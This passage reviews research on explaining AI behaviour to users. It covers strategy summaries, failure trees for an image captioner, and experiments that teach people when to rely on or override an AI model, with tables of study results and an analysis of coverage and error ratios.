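People who saw random scenes without maps chose the better AI only slightly more often than chance. Important scenes helped people significantly on both tasks, although the difference in choosing the better AI was not significant among those who also saw maps. Maps made no significant difference on either task. There was weak evidence (p = 0.088) that people who saw important scenes described the AIs' strategies more accurately if they also had maps.

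Everyone who saw a local explanation also saw a selection of scenes, so the experiment does not show that global explanations beat local ones. As Huber and colleagues point out, anyone who explains single moves has to choose which moves to explain. The result suggests that this choice matters more than the maps, though a different local explanation might add more than they did. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced the maps with a breakdown of the rewards the AI expected from each move, and found benefits from both the breakdown and the choice of scenes.

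People can pick the better of two players without knowing where either one fails. Huber and colleagues cite two earlier studies that came closer to testing whether people know where an AI fails. In one, strategy summaries helped people recognize the situations in which an AI needed more training. In the other, they helped people decide whether to trust an AI in a particular situation.

However, a summary built from the AI's own estimates can leave out scenes where the AI doesn't predict a danger. The AI may value all its moves about equally in such a scene, so the method would give the scene low importance. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that pick out situations where an AI is undecided, since these may reveal its limitations. But these methods would also miss errors that the AI makes with confidence.

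A summary made of scenes from ordinary play also can't show how an agent behaves in unusual situations. The Amidar player in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* would have looked skilful in such a summary, because it failed only after the researchers altered the board.

### Summaries of the errors

A developer who knows the right answers can summarize the errors directly with a failure tree, which approximates the error boundary, f, rather than the model's output, h(x), as a surrogate tree does. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) built failure trees with a set of tools called Pandora, using an image-captioning system as their test case.

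Online workers first listed the objects and activities in 1,000 images and judged whether each image's caption would be satisfactory for a visually impaired person. They approved 57.8 percent of the captions. An algorithm then sorted the images into 30 topics by the objects they contained. For each topic, Pandora trained a decision tree to predict whether the workers would approve a caption.

The kitchen tree showed that captions often failed when someone in the picture was standing. People preferred captions that mentioned a more specific activity, such as cooking. Other trees used the system's own detections. Captions for baseball scenes were usually wrong if the system had labeled something as a kite.

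The next table shows how often the trees for several topics predicted the workers' verdicts correctly, compared with someone who always predicted approval.

| Topic | Always predicting approval | Failure tree |
|---|---|---|
| Snowboarding | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Kitchens | 58.6% | 76.7% |
| Baseball | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Waterfronts | 60.4% | 67.0% |
| Trains | 77.4% | 77.5% |

The trees clearly helped with some topics and not with others, though topics averaged only about 33 images each, so the figures for each one are uncertain. A single tree for all the images, using the same lists of objects and activities, was right 59.7 percent of the time, hardly better than always predicting approval. The signs of a bad caption differed too much between topics for one tree to work well. A user might need to learn many separate rules, and in the assembly-line game of Bansal and colleagues, people did worse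 with two rules than with one.

Pandora's trees also depend on how the algorithm groups the images. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) raises this limitation and proposes that developers start from failures people have reported and look for similar cases. This could reveal problems that no automatic grouping would separate, but only if someone notices the first failure.

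Nushi and colleagues made Pandora for developers. They thought trees based on the content of images could also help customers and end users know what to expect, but they tested only how well the trees predicted failures. No user tried to learn from a tree or used one to decide which captions to accept.

Many of the trees would need changes before users could apply them. A blind person may know that a photo shows their kitchen, but not whether anyone in it is standing. They also can't tell that the system has detected a kite if the caption doesn't mention it. A rule about the caption's words would be easier to use. For example, the system detected cats in 20 percent of the images, but only 3.8 percent contained one, so at least four out of five of these detections were false. If these false detections often appear in captions, users could learn to doubt any caption that mentions a cat.

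Summaries of chatbot errors have a similar problem. Potts and Sudhof sorted invisible failures into eight types, intended for developers, scientists and policy makers, and found that the mix of types seemed stable in newer models. But a type such as the "walkaway" describes what happens after a bad answer. A user would need to know which requests tend to produce bad answers to decide whether to trust the next one.

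## Can users be taught where a model fails?

A failure tree shows a developer where a model errs, but users still have to learn what the tree contains. Attempts to teach them directly usually take five steps.

1. Find groups of inputs on which the model errs unusually often, using inputs whose right answers the developer knows.
2. Describe each group in words, for example "linear equations in one variable". Researchers call such a description a failure pattern.
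3. Teach users the descriptions and what to do about them, such as not using the model for those equations.
4. Let users practise on examples, and tell them after each one whether they chose well.
5. Test them on further examples without help.

The first step compares the model's outputs with the right answers. It therefore avoids Chen and colleagues' objection that an explanation calculated from the model alone contains no information about the right answer.

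### Warnings next to the case

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested giving users behaviour descriptions without lessons or practice. A behaviour description gives details of how an AI performs on a group of inputs, for instance that a filter wrongly flags marketing emails as spam 53 percent of the time. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping the descriptions short, limiting them to common or serious failures, and making sure users can act on them.

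The study's 225 participants looked for fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some had an AI's advice, and some had both the advice and descriptions of the AI's weaknesses. The researchers made up the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak group and one of five in another. For the reviews, the weak groups were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. Whenever an item came from a weak group, participants with the descriptions saw how accurate the AI was on that group.

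People who had the AI with descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. But adding the descriptions did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy compared with giving them the AI alone. On satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90 percent of the time, and neither the AI alone nor the AI with descriptions made a significant difference.

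The descriptions clearly helped with woodpeckers. The AI often confused red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, and people who saw only its answers did worse on these birds than people who had no AI. Those who also read that the AI confused the two species did about as well as people working alone, because they could tell the birds apart and only needed a reason to check the AI's answer.

With the fake reviews, descriptions did not help people do better on the weak groups. A review is either real or fake, so someone told that the AI is right 20 percent of the time would be right 80 percent of the time by giving the opposite answer. Reversing the AI's answer in both weak groups and accepting it everywhere else would give 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 right answers out of 30, compared with the AI's own 22. Participants averaged fewer than 22 in all three conditions. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions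 did not make it clear enough whether to override the AI. People also needed time to make use of the descriptions, and their accuracy rose by about 0.6 points with each review, or roughly 18 points over the whole task.

Because the warnings appeared on the screen, nobody had to remember which groups of cases the AI was weak on or recognize cases that belonged to them. The experiment shows what people do when they know the AI is weak on a case. Acting on that knowledge is easier than learning where the AI is weak.

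### Teaching by examples

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) describes a way to teach people when to rely on a classifier, so that they can decide from memory. The method assumes that people judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember. An algorithm picks the teaching examples one at a time. At each step, it chooses the example and the size of the region around it that would most improve the decisions of someone who learns this way. With an image classifier, four examples raised a simulated learner's accuracy from 91 to 96 percent.

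People learned less reliably. Fifty participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could press a button to let an AI answer instead. The simulated AI was either always right or always wrong on each of 11 topics, such as music or soccer. Participants first worked through nine teaching questions. After each one, they saw the right answer and the AI's answer, looked at two contrasting questions and a list of typical words, and wrote down a lesson. They then answered 15 more questions without feedback, with their lessons still on the screen.

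Of the 50 participants, 25 wrote the right lessons, 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. One lesson that was too broad was "AI is good at people", when the AI was good only at musicians. People with the right lessons averaged 62.8 and the rest 53.5 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how well the words of an answer match the right one. Careful people may both write better lessons and read passages better, so the lessons may not account for the whole difference.

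The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, and an untaught group scored 57.6. But only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The teaching may have made up for this disadvantage, so the similar scores don't show that it was useless.

People with the right lessons often failed to follow them. They let the AI answer about half of the questions and scored only 53 on those, compared with 74 on the questions they answered themselves. The AI could answer seven of the 15 questions. If people had handed over exactly those seven and scored 74 on the other eight, their total score would have been about 86. The lessons covered only nine of the 11 topics, so nobody could have quite reached that score, but the two missing topics can't explain the whole gap between it and people's actual score.

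### Teaching by rules

If half of the learners describe a pattern wrongly, a developer might do better to supply the description. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a system that does this automatically. It uses records of when people rely on an AI without any teaching to find groups of similar cases where their habits lead to mistakes. A language model then describes each group and revises the description when given counterexamples. For example, the model first described one group as highways at night in any weather. After it was given a picture of a city street full of cars, which was outside the group, it added that the highways had little traffic.

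In the lessons, participants worked on an example from each group, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the description and looked at more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred street photographs with the help of an image-recognition model. The other was to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection covering subjects from anatomy to marketing, with the help of GPT-3.5's answers. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

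| | Traffic lights | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, no lessons, advice on screen about when to use it | 81.4 | 69.8 |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points, and people who took them did better than either people or the AI alone. On MMLU, the lessons made no difference, and on-screen advice may have done harm.

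Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the MMLU result. First, GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, for example when a question did not specify which president it was about, so people already had some warning. Second, people were about 20 points less accurate than GPT-3.5, so even perfect teaching might not have helped. If GPT-3.5 gets 60 percent of a group of questions right and a person working alone gets 53 percent, learning to distrust GPT-3.5 on those questions and answer alone lowers the person's accuracy by seven points.

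The untaught participants also had some information about the AI's failures, because everyone received a card listing its accuracy on several kinds of input. Some of this information was hard to use. For example, the traffic-light card listed 62 percent accuracy for images with one to four traffic lights, but participants would have to count the lights to know whether that figure applied, and the count would already give them the answer.

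### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham and colleagues went through the steps of teaching to find out why it had failed on MMLU. One possibility was that GPT-3.5 had no failure patterns worth learning, because its errors were scattered over many small groups. To check this, they defined two measures for a group of questions:

coverage = (wrong answers in the group) / (all wrong answers)

error ratio = (wrong answers in the group) / (right answers in the group)

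Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. If 30 of the questions are about fractions and the model gets ten of them wrong, that group has a coverage of 20 percent and an error ratio of 10 wrong answers to 20 right ones, or 0.5. A vaguer group, such as "complex problems", might contain 45 of the errors and 600 right answers. Its coverage is 90 percent, but its error ratio is only 0.075, so a user who avoided the model on all complex problems would lose 600 right answers.

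Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three was wrong. They used the subjects that MMLU already assigns to its questions. They also used MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skills they require.

| Model and questions | Patterns worth teaching | Share of all errors covered |
|---|---|---|
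| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health subjects | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics subjects | 5 | 100% |

MMLU therefore contained patterns that users could be taught. All five mathematics subjects passed the cutoff, so one short rule against using GPT-3.5 for mathematics would cover them.

The MathCAMPS analysis excluded one skill on which accuracy was 0 percent, because such an extreme case would have distorted the results. If the models really failed at this skill every time, it would be the best pattern to teach, since users who stopped relying on the models for it would lose no correct answers.

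With other patterns, users who stop using the model for a group do give up right answers. At an error ratio of 0.5, they lose two right answers for each error they avoid. At the earlier stakes, where a right answer gains 4 points and a wrong one loses 16, the three answers together are worth 2 × 4 − 16 = −8 points, so users should avoid them. If a wrong answer lost only 4 points, they would be worth 2 × 4 − 4 = 4 points, and users should accept them.

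By the earlier rule for when to accept an output, with a gain g and a loss l, avoiding the model pays when

error ratio > g / l.

For the doctor in the readmission example, the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25, so a cutoff of 0.5 would omit patterns the doctor should know. For someone who loses no more from an error than they gain from a right answer, the threshold is at least 1, and with the same cutoff they would learn to reject answers they should accept. Stringham and colleagues recommend choosing the cutoff with the people it affects, or testing the teaching at several cutoffs.

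Even a well-chosen pattern may not cover most of a model's errors. GPT-4o's one pattern covers 112 of every 1,000 errors the model made on MathCAMPS. A user who learned the pattern perfectly and rejected every answer that fit it would lose as many as 224 right answers and still face the other 888 errors.

### Finding the patterns automatically

Few developers have questions already sorted this neatly, so most need a way to discover patterns automatically. Stringham and colleagues tested whether four methods could recover the patterns that the researchers had already found using the labels. A language model compared each known pattern with the closest description a method had produced and rated the match from 1 to 5. The researchers judged that a description rated 4 was usually detailed enough to teach, while one rated 3 often lacked something important and could mislead.

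| How the method works | GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | GPT-3.5, MMLU health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a language model all the errors | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| Contrasts errors with right answers | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| Groups similar questions, as in the 2023 lessons | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Maps similar questions as a network and merges groups with many errors | no result | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

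The simplest method usually did best, but no method was reliable across models and subjects. The method behind the 2023 lessons never averaged above 3.25 on any model tested, so poor descriptions may help explain why those lessons failed on MMLU. For errors in abstract algebra, for instance, it produced a description about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would not help a user recognize an algebra question.

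The ratings may be unfair to some methods. A method could find a real pattern that cuts across subjects, such as questions with double negatives, and still get a low rating because no label matches it. On the other hand, the ratings don't penalize a method for extra descriptions that are wrong, which users would also have to learn.

### What the taught users learned

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the 2023 study had used the wrong test, so they measured how well people predicted the AI's errors instead of team accuracy. They reused the study's MMLU questions and descriptions with 20 people, all doctoral students in language technology or their friends. For each of 20 questions, participants said they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then received the lessons and judged the same questions again.

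Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average effect was large (0.88 standard deviations). Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 points for people with one.

These results are weaker evidence for teaching than they appear. No group answered the questions twice without lessons in between, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the questions a second time. The researchers had also added five questions that matched none of the descriptions, to test whether participants would notice the mismatch. Nobody could notice it before learning the descriptions, so scores on these questions started at 0 and rose to 63 percent. If the five were among the 20 scored questions, they would account for about 16 points of improvement, as much as the typical participant gained in total.

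The comparison with the 2023 study is also uncertain. Stringham and colleagues did not measure team accuracy again. They could also answer their participants' questions about the task in person, while Mozannar and colleagues had recruited strangers online. Either the different tests or the different participants could explain the different results.

The results by subject show more clearly what people took from the lessons.

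| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People improved in three subjects, all of which the descriptions mentioned, and got worse in three that the descriptions left out. One description said that the AI does well on sociology. People seem to have applied this to moral scenarios, where they predicted failure 16 times before the lessons and three times afterwards. Another said that the AI tends to fail on mathematics and quantitative calculations, and people may have extended this to statistics and machine learning. They had learned the rules but over-generalised them, because the descriptions didn't say where each rule stopped applying.

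### Does practice teach by itself?

People in the 2023 lessons and in Stringham and colleagues' study both read descriptions and practised with feedback, so either could have helped them. Practice can work alone. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment, people learned to predict errors better from 50 images with feedback and no descriptions. They learned from far fewer examples than the automatic failure predictors in *It Takes Two to Tango*, which used the same system and trained on about 81,000.

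The traffic-light study comes closest to measuring what descriptions add to practice. People who practised with feedback but read no descriptions were right 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.2 percent for people who had no lessons and 82.6 percent for people who had full lessons. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task does not explain the whole benefit of their lessons. But the practice and full-lesson groups differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups' examples also came from groups of images found by different methods. To isolate the effect of the descriptions, an experiment would have to give all participants the same examples but only half the participants the descriptions, then test how well they predict errors.

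People probably need both a description and practice. Half of the people who practised on the Wikipedia questions never worked out the right lessons, which a description would have given them. Those who took "sociology" to include moral scenarios had a description but read it too broadly, and practice on questions just outside each rule might have corrected this.

Research on robots has looked more closely at how people should practise, although it teaches them to predict what a robot will do, not when it will fail. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) used a simulated delivery robot that avoids mud unless the detour is too long. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud but goes straight through when a detour would take four, an observer can infer roughly how long a detour it will accept. After a few such demonstrations,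 the program asks the person to predict the robot's path. If the prediction is wrong, the program shows the right path, gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake and tests the person again.

The method relies on the testing effect, a finding from education research that people learn more when they spend part of their study time answering test questions. People taught this way made predictions with 43 percent less regret than people taught with a baseline method. Regret is how much worse the predicted path is than the robot's best path, by the robot's own scoring.

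Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried to improve the practice. One group predicted the robot's path, a second also explained its predictions, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and corrected it. The wrong paths were common mistakes earlier learners had made in predicting the robot's path, not failures of the robot. All three groups got feedback on incorrect answers.

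The type of practice had no significant effect, either immediately or a day or so later. The abstract still reports better retention for the two groups that wrote explanations, because they improved slightly between the tests while the other group got worse. With 39 participants, only 30 of whom took the second test, this trend could easily be due to chance. Everyone practised, so the study can't show whether practice is better than none. Its delayed test is worth copying, because users would have to remember failure patterns for months, and the studies that taught those patterns tested people soon afterwards.

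### When errors become rare

Teaching may get harder as models improve. GPT-4o had one teachable pattern in MathCAMPS, while GPT-3.5 had five. One pattern is easier to remember, but it covered a much smaller share of the errors, so learning it would protect users less. Stringham and colleagues also found no link between the number of patterns a model had and how well the discovery methods recovered them.

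Part of the drop from five patterns to one may come from the fixed cutoff. Suppose a model gets 60 answers wrong and 100 right in some group, for an error ratio of 0.6. A better model that makes half as many errors in every group gets 30 wrong and 130 right in this one. The ratio falls to 0.23 and the pattern drops off the list, although its coverage and the distribution of errors across groups are unchanged. The comparison also uses only one set of school problems, and the models are now old.

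Teaching users through practice examples is harder when the model is more accurate. The image system in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study was wrong about 42 percent of the time, so 50 practice images contained around 21 errors. With a model that is right 99 percent of the time, most sets of 50 random examples would contain no errors. A teacher would have to choose errors deliberately, then make sure users did not conclude that the model often fails. The developer would also need far more test data to find patterns in the errors, and might have to repeat the work after an update.

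Users of such a model may need to use what they learn to choose which answers to check, rather than which to reject. If its errors are ten times as common in one group as they are overall, it is still right 90 percent of the time there, and the error ratio is only 0.11. At the doctor's stakes, a user who can only accept those answers or do without them should still accept them. But a user with time to check 100 answers would find about ten errors by checking that group, and about one by checking at random.
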